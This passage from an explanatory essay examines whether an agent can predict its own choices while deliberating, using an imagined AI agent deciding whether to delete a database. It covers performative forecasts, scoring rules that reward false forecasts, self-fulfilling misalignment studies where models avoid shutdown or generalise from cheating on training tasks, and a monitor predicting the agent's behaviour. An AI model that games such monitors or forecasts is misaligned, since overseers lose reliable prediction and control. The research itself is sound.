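So far, the engineers have questioned the agent before it faces a decision or after it has made one, but they could also question it while it is deciding. Suppose the agent has written 1,000 tokens for and against deleting a database, and they stop it to ask how likely it is to go ahead. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi, 2007) argues that a rational agent shouldn't have an answer, because it shouldn't assign a probability to any of its options while it is still choosing between them. Other philosophers disagree, and the dispute affects what a forecaster can learn from a self-report at each stage of a decision.

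### A weak and a strong version

Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* separates two versions of the thesis. In the weak version, an agent making a choice gives none of its options a probability of 0 or 1. In the strong version, it gives them no probability at all. The database agent could put the chance of deletion at 0.7 under the weak version but not under the strong one. Most supporters apply the thesis only to the choice an agent is currently making, so the agent may still predict what it will choose next week or what another agent will choose now.

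Levi prefers a different weak version, in which the agent must regard every option as a serious possibility. The two versions differ only in unusual cases, such as a choice among infinitely many equally likely options, where each option has a probability of 0 but could still be chosen.

The strong version also rules out probabilities for events that depend on the choice. Suppose the agent thinks the user will complain with probability 0.5 if it deletes the database and 0.1 if it asks first. If it also puts the overall probability of a complaint at 0.42, its probability for deletion has to be

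P(delete) = (0.42 − 0.1) / (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8.

If an agent has no probability for a deletion it is still considering, it can't have one for a complaint that depends on the deletion either. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek treats this consequence as a reason to doubt the thesis that agents can't assign probabilities to choices they are still making, though he grants that the thesis's supporters can accept it.

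### The betting argument

Philosophers often measure a person's probabilities by the bets the person would accept. If someone is equally willing to buy or sell a bet that costs 90 and pays 200 if it rains, their betting rate for rain, and so their probability of rain, is 90/200, or 0.45.

Wolfgang Spohn argued in the 1970s that this method fails for an agent's own options. Suppose asking the user is worth 10 to the database agent and deleting the database is worth 9, so without a bet it would ask. Someone now offers the agent one of three bets that it will delete the database.

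| Bet on deleting | Betting rate | Gain if the agent deletes | Value of deleting with the bet | Best course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 10, pays 15 | 0.67 | 5 | 14 | Take the bet and delete |
| Costs 1, pays 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 9.5 | Refuse the bet and ask |
| Costs 40, pays 45 | 0.89 | 5 | 14 | Take the bet and delete |

The agent should refuse the second bet and accept the third, even though the third has worse odds. No fixed probability of deletion could justify both choices. If the agent gains more than 1 by winning, deleting becomes the better option, so it can accept the bet and then delete to guarantee the win.

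Spohn argues that an agent has no probabilities for its own options because it has no betting rates for them. He assumes that an agent has a probability for something only if it has a betting rate for it, and that the appeal of a bet on the agent's own action depends on the gain, whatever the rate.

Rabinowicz points out that this calculation assumes an agent that accepts the bet will then delete the database. The agent could be sure of that only if it were sure of always doing what is best. But then it would usually also be sure which option it would choose, which even the weak version rules out. He repairs the argument by dropping the assumption. The offer of a bet makes deletion more likely, so we can't infer from the agent's response how likely deletion was before the offer.

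He accepts the repaired argument but concludes instead that probabilities and betting rates can differ. Hájek agrees, and gives the example of a bet that pays him a million dollars if he falls asleep tonight. He is normally confident that he will fall asleep, but with so much money at stake he would lie awake worrying. The bet would ruin any measurement of his usual confidence, which he clearly had before anyone offered it. This seems a good reply to anyone who thinks of a probability as a degree of confidence that bets only help to measure.

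### Levi's argument

Levi's main argument also uses bets, but it turns on what it means to have a choice:

1. An option is open to an agent only if the agent isn't certain that it will reject it.
2. If an agent has probabilities for its options and bases its betting rates on them, it must be certain that it will choose a best option.
3. For such an agent, only the best options are open.
4. Principles of rational choice have a purpose only if they sometimes rule out an option that is open.
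5. An agent that wants to use these principles should therefore not give its options probabilities of this kind.

The second step depends on the agent being able to choose an action and a bet together. Suppose it pays 5 for a bet that returns 5 if it asks the user. If it then asks, it still ends up with 10, which is more than it can get by deleting. It should therefore be willing to pay any price up to the full payout, so asking has a betting rate of 1 and deleting has a rate of 0.

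Rabinowicz replies that being willing to do two things together doesn't imply being willing to do one of them alone. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but shouldn't accelerate if there is any doubt that they will change lanes. Similarly, an agent that isn't sure it will ask has no reason to risk 5 just to get 5 back. Levi answers that an agent can't have this doubt while it is deciding, because it controls both the action and the bet. To consider the bet on its own, it would have to stop treating the action as something it can choose.

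Hájek rejects other steps in Levi's argument. He argues that someone who is certain to order red wine can still order white, so certainty doesn't close off an option in the ordinary sense. He also notes that an agent can be certain it will choose a best option without knowing which option that is. The database agent may have to read several logs before it can tell whether asking is better, and until then it can reasonably be unsure what it will do. Levi's argument works best for an agent that has nothing to deliberate about because it sees at once which option is best.

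### Whether such probabilities have any use

Levi calls the probabilities an agent gives its own options "a useless epiphenomenon" as far as deliberation is concerned, though he doesn't claim that the agent contradicts itself by giving them. Spohn had argued much the same, and saw no reason to attribute a probability to an agent if it makes no difference to the choice. For example, an agent choosing between deleting data and asking first needs to know what would happen if it did each, including whether anyone still needs the data. Knowing how likely it is to delete the data doesn't help it compare the two.

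James Joyce accepts part of this. In a paper on his work, Liu and Price report that he considers it always a fallacy to reason that one should do something because one is likely to do it. But he thinks the probabilities an agent assigns to its own choices help to explain how it comes to act. As the agent finds reasons to delete the database, it becomes more confident that it will decide to do so, and once it is certain, it has made the decision. Believing something because it looks attractive is normally wishful thinking, but this belief is justified because holding it helps to make it true.

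Rabinowicz doubts that an agent would have to lose the probability it assigns to its own choice just because that probability is useless. If the agent predicted an hour ago that it would probably ask, it still has the evidence for that prediction when it begins to deliberate. Such a prediction might also save the agent effort, since it needn't think hard about an unattractive option that it will almost certainly reject.

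Some choices are difficult to describe without probabilities for the agent's own options. In a well-known puzzle, Death waits for a traveller in one of two cities and is good at predicting where people go. The more the traveller leans towards one city, the more likely it is that Death is there, which is a reason to go to the other. The traveller can go back and forth like this only by noticing which way they are leaning. Hájek adds that Brian Skyrms built a theory in which agents deliberate by repeatedly revising the probabilities of their own options. Spohn replied to Rabinowicz that decision theory isn't meant to describe the process of deliberating. The disagreement therefore appears to be partly about what a theory of decisions should explain.

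### How much of the dispute is about words

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think that much of the disagreement comes from different uses of "credence", the usual term for a subjective probability, and "deliberation". They first address Hájek's complaint that, if the thesis is true, an agent loses its probabilities when it starts deliberating and regains them when it stops, without any new evidence to justify either change. They reply that such gaps are common. An old-fashioned airport arrivals board shows no time while its flaps are turning. Similarly, a detective who was 75% sure before lunch that the butler did it, and then found a new clue, may have no settled probability while spending the afternoon working out what to think.

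Whether the detective has a credence all afternoon depends on whether the word covers her remembered 75% or only a number she would currently act on. Whether an agent has a probability for a choice it is still making depends on the definition in the same way. Its phone could keep a running forecast of the choice, and whether the agent then has a probability depends on whether we count the phone as part of the agent.

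Liu and Price do defend one version of the thesis, based on an idea from the philosopher Richard Moran. When people want to know whether they believe it is raining, they normally consider the weather, not their own minds. In the same way, someone who is deciding what to do normally answers "What will you do?" by considering what to do. They imagine a guest whose landlady asks whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order toast today. While he is making up his mind, the second question only repeats the first. This version assumes that an agent is whatever takes responsibility for the answer, so it doesn't apply to the phone.

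Liu and Price apply this diagnosis to Joyce in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019). Frank Ramsey, who helped found the theory of subjective probability, defined probabilities by an agent's choices among gambles. A gamble on the agent's current choice only adds a reward to one option, so the strong thesis follows from his definition. Joyce rejects the thesis because he counts a half-formed intention as a kind of belief. But he also holds that agents may ignore evidence about what they are likely to do while they are deciding it, and Liu and Price think this point is what matters to the thesis's supporters.

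### Using evidence about oneself

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova agrees that the strong thesis goes too far but thinks Hájek overlooks a real problem. In an example she takes from Berislav Marušić, someone who has kept 30% of their past exercise resolutions is deciding whether to train for a marathon. In a variant, the runner would certainly train but has only a 30% chance of getting a place in the race through a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases. But the runner can decide to keep training, whereas they can't decide to win a lottery, so treating their own effort like a lottery draw would be a mistake and could cause them to fail.

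Vavova thinks deliberation "complicates" prediction by changing how an agent should use evidence about itself. She doesn't conclude that the runner should ignore the 30%. A smoker who knows that most attempts to quit fail can arrange support beforehand. Likewise, a database agent with a record of deleting things too readily shouldn't treat the next deletion as settled, but it could use the record as a reason to ask the user to restrict its permissions. Vavova's claim is much easier to defend than the strong thesis, because it lets the agent keep assigning a probability to its own choice.

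### Predicting and intending

Many philosophers explain the difference between predicting and deciding by saying that a person has two standpoints, one as an observer and one as an agent. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, a draft for the Aristotelian Society, argues that this picture causes more confusion than it removes. She proposes instead that predicting and deciding answer two different questions, each with its own kind of reason. A tennis player who asks whether she will lose a match looks for evidence, such as her opponent's form. If she asks whether to lose it, she looks for reasons in favour of losing, such as saving her strength. She can come to expect a loss by answering either question, but she can form an intention to lose only by answering the second.

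An agent's prediction that it will do something never settles the question of whether to do it. Hieronymi imagines scientists who have put a chip in someone's brain and announce that they will make her decide to go for a walk. Even if she believes them, she won't be walking intentionally until she has made that decision.

But she also thinks a person can hold a firm prediction about a decision while still making it. Suppose a close friend is certain that you will adopt a child, and you trust the friend so completely that you become certain too. You may still not have made the decision, because you don't yet find the reasons convincing. You don't need to give up the prediction as you come to find them convincing.

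Hieronymi distinguishes being certain of an outcome from being unable to influence it. A person with a 30% risk of a genetic disease doesn't know whether they will get it, but may be unable to change the risk. The adoption is certain but still depends on your decision. If she is right, even the weak thesis is false. Levi could reply that someone who is truly certain has no open choice left, but that assumes the first step of his argument.

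In her view, problems arise when people predict they will do something they think they shouldn't. A professor who ought to write a review but expects to put it off forever can sensibly decline the invitation. His prediction is one of his reasons for declining, which would be hard to understand if prediction and decision belonged to separate standpoints.

### What this means for self-reports

These arguments are about rational agents in general, and it is debatable whether a language model has beliefs or intentions in the same sense. Even so, what the engineers can learn from a self-report depends on when the agent gives it.

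If someone asks an agent in a separate conversation what it would do with an unused database, its answer is a prediction, which is wrong if the agent then does something else. If the agent has finished reasoning and writes "I will ask the user first", it is announcing an intention. If it then deletes the database, the announcement may have correctly reported a decision that the agent failed to carry out. Such announcements may predict the agent's actions very well, but their accuracy mainly shows that the agent does what it has just said it will do. It is not evidence that the agent could have predicted its choice before it began to reason.

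A report made partway through reasoning is harder to interpret. "I will probably delete it" could be a repeat of an earlier prediction, a half-formed intention, or one of several ideas that the agent writes down and later drops. Asking for a probability at this point may not help, because the question may prompt the agent to finish deliberating and report the result.

Engineers can avoid disturbing the original run by asking a copy what the original will choose, but the copy may also answer by making the decision itself. If the choice is still partly random, the copy's decision is one random draw, which on average predicts the original's choice less accurately than always naming the more likely action.

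An observer can still forecast the agent, and Levi does not object to predicting other people's choices. Even if the agent has no probability for deleting the database while it deliberates, copies of it run from that point would delete the database at some rate. The engineers can estimate that rate by rerunning the agent, or they can use a probe if the decision is already readable in the activations. The strong thesis would limit what they can learn by asking the agent, but it would not change the maximum accuracy of a forecast hidden from the agent.

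## Forecasts that the model is told

In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, the philosopher Amanda Askell imagines a machine that predicts people's next actions with 99% accuracy, provided they haven't seen its predictions. One test subject, Bob, likes to rebel. If someone tells him there is at least a 50% chance that he will do something, he refuses to do it, and if the stated chance is lower, he does it. The researchers ask the machine what Bob will do after reading its answer.

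Whatever the machine answers, Bob will make it wrong. Askell traces the problem to three assumptions that can't all be true:

1. Prediction: there is a process that accurately predicts the outcome of every process.
2. Rebellion: there is a process that, given a prediction of its own behaviour, always does something else.
3. Co-implementation: the two processes can run together, so that the rebel receives the predictor's output.

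In similar puzzles, people usually give up Prediction or Rebellion. The halting problem counts against Prediction. In the grandfather paradox, where a time traveller sets out to kill his grandfather, most philosophers give up Rebellion and conclude that he must fail. Askell finds it unsatisfactory to give up Co-implementation, which would mean that Bob and the machine could never communicate, perhaps because the machine broke down at every attempt. She is inclined to accept that nobody can always predict agents like Bob, even with full information about them and even if they never choose at random. This doesn't worry her much, because the limit applies only to predictions that influence what they predict.

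Bob isn't necessarily irrational. Joyce objects to doing something because one is likely to do it, but Askell points out that this objection doesn't apply to Bob, because a person who enjoys defying predictions has a good reason to take them into account. The database agent might have a more ordinary reason to do so. If its instructions include a forecast that it will delete the database with probability 0.9, it might read this as a warning that it acts too hastily, and ask the user first. It might also read the forecast as a sign that everyone expects a deletion, and go ahead.

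### The paradox of predictability

Bob's case is a version of an older puzzle. In a deterministic universe, the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later, so a being that knew both completely should be able to predict anything. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes such a being trying to predict a box with a red light and a green light. The box receives a prediction of which light it will flash, then flashes the other one. The box is easy to build, but even this being can't give it a correct prediction.

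The debate grew after a 1965 paper by Michael Scriven. In one of his versions, the predictor keeps its answer secret, but its opponent has the same information, works out what the predictor will conclude, and does the opposite. That led to arguments about which of the two could calculate faster. Ismael avoids them by making the predictor reveal its answer to the box. More information, time or computing power then doesn't help the predictor, because the box always acts after it receives the prediction.

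Several philosophers have tried to explain how an outcome can be both determined and unpredictable. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst credits Rummens and Cuypers (2010) with showing that predictability depends on where the predictor is. A predictor outside the universe could foresee everything, including how the box will respond to a prediction made inside it. But an embedded predictor's forecast is a physical event, so the box can react to it. Ismael adds that no embedded predictor could know enough, because past events fix the future only if nothing else exists that could interfere, and local observation can't establish that.

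Gijsbers (2021), whose work Dorst also discusses, sees a solution in the puzzle's similarity to the halting problem. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, objects that the halting problem concerns what a program will do over unlimited time, whereas the box flashes at a known moment. In his version, the predictor has to announce its forecast by pressing a green or a red button, and each button turns on the light of the other colour. A bystander who sees which button the predictor presses knows which light will come on. Syrakos thinks the paradox reveals nothing about determinism and shows only that nobody can predict an event while acting to make that prediction false.

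This seems the most useful reading for anyone forecasting an AI model, because it doesn't affect forecasters who keep their forecasts from the model. Suppose the database agent behaves like Bob, and an engineer tells the agent that it will delete the database with probability 0.9. The engineer is bound to be wrong because he has to show the agent his forecast. But a colleague who knows about the message can correctly predict that the agent will ask the user instead, as long as she keeps her prediction from the agent. She can check it by running copies of the agent on a text that includes the engineer's message.

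### Response functions and fixed points

Most agents are probably less extreme than Bob. They might change their behaviour only slightly when they read a forecast, and might move towards it rather than away from it. A response function f describes such reactions. If someone tells the agent that it will delete the database with probability p, f(p) is the actual probability that it does. Engineers could measure f by adding this forecast to the instructions of 100 copies of the agent, counting the deletions, and repeating this for other values of p.

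A revealed forecast p is correct if f(p) = p, that is, if p is a fixed point of f. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) cites Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) and Simon (1954) for this idea.

The table shows how often three imaginary agents would delete the database after reading a forecast.

| Announced probability of deletion | Bob's rule | Contrary agent | Conforming agent |
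|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

Bob's rule has no fixed point. He always acts with a probability of 0 or 1, so only a forecast of 0 or 1 could be correct, but he acts when told 0 and doesn't when told 1. This is possible because his probability of acting jumps from 1 to 0 when the forecast reaches 0.5.

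If f is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, there is at least one correct forecast. Because f(p) is a probability, the difference f(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1. By the intermediate value theorem, the difference must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and at that point f(p) = p. With more than two actions, a forecast is a list of probabilities that add up to 1. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) covers this case with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that any continuous function from such lists to such lists leaves at least one of them unchanged.

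The contrary agent follows the rule f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p. A forecast p is correct only if f(p) = p, so the only correct forecast is 0.5. Engineers who didn't know the rule might announce 0.9 and find that the agent deletes in only 18% of runs. If they then announced 0.18, the rate would rise to 75.6%, and if they announced 0.756, it would fall to 29.5%. Each announcement is 20% closer to 0.5 than the one before, and after 17 corrections they would be within 0.01 of it.

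The correct forecast isn't much use to the engineers, though, because an agent that has read it deletes the database half the time, and nobody can predict its choice with more than 50% accuracy. If the engineers announce the incorrect forecast of 0.9 instead, the agent asks in 82% of runs, so a colleague who predicts that it will ask, without telling it, can be right 82% of the time.

The conforming agent's rule is an S-shaped curve,

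f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Oesterheld and colleagues use this formula for a newspaper's AI system that forecasts a bank run, which readers may cause by withdrawing their money. The formula has three fixed points: 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the database agent responded like this, an engineer who announced either 0.1 or 0.9 would be correct without knowing anything about the databases, but the agent would delete nine times as many of them after a forecast of 0.9. If the engineer kept replacing the forecast with the observed rate, it would rise to 0.9 from a starting point of 0.7 and fall to 0.1 from a starting point of 0.5.

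Ismael describes a limiting case in which someone asks an oracle what answer it is about to display. Whatever it displays will be correct, so it can choose any answer. An agent with f(p) = p would also make every forecast true. A good record on forecasts that the agent was told is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster understands the agent, unless we know how much the agent conforms to what it is told.

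Language models may not respond continuously to a forecast. They read it as text, and could treat "49%" and "50%" very differently, as Bob does. Randomness in a model's choice might smooth out the jump. If Bob's probability of acting fell steeply but continuously from 1 to 0 around an announced forecast of 50%, some forecast in that range would be correct. It could still be hard to find, because a small error in the announcement would greatly change his behaviour.

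### When accuracy rewards the wrong forecast

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. The Brier score and log loss both have this property, but only if the forecast doesn't influence the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when it does, the forecast with the best expected score can differ from what the forecaster believes.

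Suppose the database agent leans towards whatever it reads, with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The fixed point is 0.6. With a revealed forecast, the expected Brier score is

f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (f(p) − p)²,

where the first term is again the unavoidable uncertainty and the second the penalty for stating the wrong probability. At 0.6 the penalty is zero, and the score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the forecaster announces 1.0 instead, the agent deletes the database in 80% of runs. The forecast is wrong by 0.2, which adds a penalty of 0.04, but the uncertainty falls to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the total is only 0.20.

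For this agent, the formula simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1p, so the score improves as the announced probability rises. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy, and not about whether the databases survive, should therefore announce that deletion is certain. That forecast is false, and announcing it raises the share of databases the agent deletes from 60% to 80%.

With the conforming agent, the honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 each have a Brier score of 0.09. Announcing 1.0 makes the agent delete in 94.6% of runs, which gives a better (lower) score of 0.054. The contrary agent is an exception because its only correct forecast, 0.5, also has the best expected score.

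A scoring rule is strictly proper if any false report lowers the expected score when the report has no influence on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every such rule can reward a wrong forecast in some situation of this kind. This can happen even if there is only one fixed point and the forecast has limited influence. If the response function were drawn at random from a suitably smooth range of possibilities, the best-scoring forecast would almost never be a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

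They also limit how large the error can be. For two actions and the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast differs from the true rate by at most

L × |p − 0.5|,

where L is the steepest slope of f. In the example with a slope of 0.5, a forecast of 1.0 could be wrong by at most 0.25, and it was wrong by 0.2. If the agent hardly reacts to forecasts, the incentive to distort them is correspondingly small. The team also simulated 948 random linear response functions with five possible outcomes. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring list of probabilities and the true one averaged 0.10.

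If there are only two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes, but it has to penalize the same mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. No proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for three or more outcomes, so this remedy would fail for the database agent if it also had the option of archiving the data.

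A forecaster has an incentive to distort its forecasts when it takes its own influence into account. It may work better to train the forecaster to treat the outcomes of its last announcement as given, fit its next forecast to them and repeat the process. It can then settle only on a fixed point. The engineers with the contrary agent arrived at 0.5 this way. Oesterheld and colleagues regard such a forecaster as potentially safer because it has no incentive to prefer one fixed point to another. Which one it reaches depends on where it starts, so with the conforming agent, an arbitrary first announcement could still determine how many databases survive.

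### Forecasts with conditions attached

Boeken and colleagues propose asking the forecaster what would happen under each possible decision. Suppose policymakers impose social distancing whenever a forecast gives more than a 50% chance of many Covid-19 infections. Suppose also that many infections always occur without distancing and never occur with it. No single probability of many infections can then be correct, for the same reason that nobody can give Bob a correct forecast. But the forecaster can say that there will be many infections without distancing and few with it. Both statements will remain true when the policymakers choose distancing.

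This works because the forecast F influences the outcome Y only through the policy A. In the notation of causal models,

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

so once we know the policy, it makes no difference what the forecaster announced. Boeken and colleagues describe A as separating the forecast from the outcome. They prove that if we know only which variables can influence which, this separation is exactly what guarantees that a correct forecast exists. Without it, some agents that fit the same diagram have a correct forecast and others, like Bob, don't.

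The database engineers could use this remedy if the user saw the forecast but the agent didn't. They might report that the agent will delete the database with probability 0.9 if it has permission to delete files, and with probability 0 if it doesn't. The user might then change the permission, but that won't make either probability wrong.

A conditional forecast is much harder to use when the agent itself reads it, because the agent's own reasoning then comes between the forecast and the decision. The engineers could make their forecast conditional on what the agent writes, for example by giving deletion a probability of 0.05 if the agent writes that it wants to be cautious. But the agent would read that forecast too, and could write the same words and still decide differently. Nothing the engineers can observe before the decision rules out the forecast's further influence on it.

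Even where separation holds, ordinary scoring rules can reward lying. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010) that also applies to a user choosing between two clean-up scripts. Script A frees enough space 50% of the time and script B 25% of the time, and the user runs whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the user runs script A, and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that script A works only 20% of the time, the user runs script B, and the expected score improves to 0.19. The user never runs script A, so the false claim isn't discovered.

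One way to remove the forecaster's incentive to steer the user towards a worse option is to reward it according to how well things turn out for the user. Boeken and colleagues add a small bonus for accuracy, which has to stay below the smallest difference in value between the user's options, so the user needs to know roughly how large that difference is. The user must also always take the option that looks best according to the forecast. The forecaster can still be wrong about the options the user rejects.

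The other solution is to remove the unavoidable uncertainty from the score and penalize only the gap between f(p) and p. For the agent with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, announcing 0.6 then costs nothing and announcing 1.0 costs 0.04, so honesty pays. Since nobody knows f(p) exactly, the scorer has to estimate the squared gap from n outcomes under the same announcement:

(r − p)² − r(1 − r) / (n − 1),

where r is the observed rate of deletion. The last term corrects for chance variation in r. The estimate is right on average for any n of at least 2, but a single outcome isn't enough.

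Engineers can get these outcomes by running copies of the agent, but a forecast was supposed to make those runs unnecessary. This scoring method also treats all fixed points alike, so the engineers would still have to choose whether to announce 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 to the conforming agent. In choosing, they would be deciding how often the agent should delete databases.

### What is known about language models

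A limited search, which may have missed some studies, found no experiment in which researchers showed a language model a forecast of what it would choose and then measured what it chose. Without such an experiment, there is no direct evidence of whether the database agent would resemble Bob, the conforming agent or neither.

The experiment would be simple. Researchers would need to tell the model a range of probabilities, including 0 and 1, and compare the results with runs that had no forecast. They would also need runs with a similar number unrelated to the model, because a high number in the prompt might affect the choice even when it isn't a forecast. Varying the source of the forecast would also be useful, since a model might treat a number from its developer as an instruction but the same number from a stranger as a challenge.

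Blandfort found that fine-tuning a model on a record of its own behaviour can teach it to make narrow self-predictions, but also changes that behaviour. The model may therefore have learned to predict an earlier version of itself. Its forecasts would be correct only if they matched what it did after the training, which is again a fixed point.

### Predictions in the training data

Language models learn from text that includes much speculation about how AI systems will behave, from research papers to science fiction. If a model learns from this text what an AI assistant typically does, and then acts accordingly, the predictions could come true because the model was trained on them. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment when the predicted behavior is harmful.

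Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One learned from ordinary text, and another from text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total and showed AI systems in difficult situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The models then answered 4,174 questions, each offering an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as avoiding shutdown. The team had written the documents to match some of the questions and used the other questions for comparison.

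| Training text | Harmful choices, questions with matching documents | Harmful choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Unlike Bob, these models conformed to what they had read. The documents about good behaviour greatly reduced harmful choices, even on questions they hadn't covered. But those about bad behaviour had only a small effect, which didn't spread to other questions. Ordinary text already contains many stories about dangerous AI, so adding more may have changed little.

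All the models then received the same training to act as helpful assistants. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text, which we wouldn't expect if the predictions were self-fulfilling. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to remove later.

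It is also unclear whether the documents worked as predictions. They explained why the AI had chosen one action and avoided the other, so the models could have learned from the reasons or copied the examples. A closer test of a response function would vary how often the AI systems in the documents misbehave, say in 10%, 50% or 90% of cases, and compare this with how often the trained model misbehaves. The models were also small, and the test covered single multiple-choice questions rather than work with tools.

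When a model is told a prediction, what it thinks the prediction is about may matter as much as the prediction itself. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and others on models that learned to cheat on their training tasks and then began to misbehave in other ways. Training on documents that broke the link between this kind of cheating and bad behaviour eliminated the wider misbehaviour. The paper also reports Evan Hubinger's concern that models may behave worse once they see themselves as superhuman AI, because existing text about such systems is much more negative.

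Later training can easily undo what a model learned from such documents. In the main experiment of *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), GLM-4.5-Air had to choose crews for trading voyages. The team first trained some versions on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then fine-tuned each version on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. When the two conflicted, the versions trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and those trained on the profit documents chose the profitable crew 92% of the time.

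The researchers then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%, and the rate of choosing profit from 92% to 46%. With another model, reading about the charter raised the rate of following it by 34 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning on examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

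Baines and colleagues also examined two rules of the charter that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. Reading about the charter raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with these rules from 19% to 53%. The increase was smaller when the documents only described dispatchers obeying the two rules, without showing particular cases. Published forecasts of how AI agents will behave are usually descriptions like these, so they may influence future models less than the results with worked examples suggest. The team cautions that AI companies may use different methods from the ones it tested.

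The fine-tuning that overrode the charter had almost no visible effect in conversation. One version of the model followed the charter 90% of the time and the other 13%, but both showed about the same knowledge of its rules and were about equally likely to say in chat that they preferred following rules to making a profit.

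## When a model knows it is being forecast

Suppose the database agent's instructions say that a monitor predicts, before every session, whether the agent will delete anything without asking. The instructions don't include the prediction, so the agent can't deliberately follow or defy it. Knowing that a forecast exists may still change what the agent does, especially if it believes the engineers have already acted on the forecast. Philosophers have argued since 1969 about how a rational agent should respond in such a case.

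### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor examines you and then sets out two boxes, one transparent and one opaque. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you to take both. The predictor fills the boxes before you choose, and you know that it is usually right.

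Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sets out the two main arguments. Suppose the predictor is right with probability R, whichever option a person chooses. On average, people then receive

one box: R × 1,000,000

both boxes: 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000.

The first amount is larger whenever the predictor's accuracy, R, is above 0.5005, which makes taking one box look better. This is evidential reasoning, which treats your choice as evidence of what the predictor expected. Causal reasoning considers only what your choice can cause. Your choice can't change what is in the opaque box, and whatever that box holds, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more, so a causal reasoner takes both at any value of R.

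If the large prize is M and the sure one is K, evidential reasoning favours one box when

R > 1/2 + K / (2M).

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) defines evidential and causal decision theory with causal models. An evidential agent chooses the action a with the highest E[U | A = a], the average utility among agents who take that action. A causal agent chooses the one with the highest E[U | do(A = a)], the average utility if an intervention made everyone take it. The two agents can choose differently even without a predictor. Suppose a gene makes people more likely to smoke and also causes cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Smokers get cancer more often, so someone using simple evidential reasoning would avoid smoking, while a causal reasoner who enjoys smoking would have no reason to stop.

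### The same goals and different decisions

A version for the database agent needs only a reward that depends on the monitor's prediction. Suppose the engineers give the agent a fast server if the monitor predicts that the agent will ask, and a slow one if it predicts that the agent will delete without asking. The agent values the fast server at 10 points and the time saved by skipping the question at 1 point.

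| Agent's decision | Monitor predicted a question | Monitor predicted a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first | 10 | 0 |
| Delete without asking | 11 | 1 |

An evidential agent that believes the monitor is right 80% of the time values asking at 8 and deleting at 3, so it asks. A causal agent with the same belief deletes, because deleting is worth one point more whatever the monitor predicted. The two agents have the same goals, so a forecaster with a probe that read those goals perfectly still could not tell which of them would delete the database.

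A forecaster who also knew how each agent reasons could easily predict both. The evidential agent's choice also depends on how accurate it thinks the monitor is. With these rewards, it deletes if it thinks the monitor is right less than 55% of the time, so it would delete if the engineers told it that the monitor's accuracy was only 52%. Publishing a monitor's accuracy could therefore change the decisions the monitor is supposed to predict.

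Neal argues that taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is rational with any predictor that present technology could provide. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) argue against causal decision theory with two scenarios in which an agent that follows it willingly loses money. A forecaster needs to know which side the agent takes but doesn't have to settle the dispute.

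### When the choice is no longer evidence

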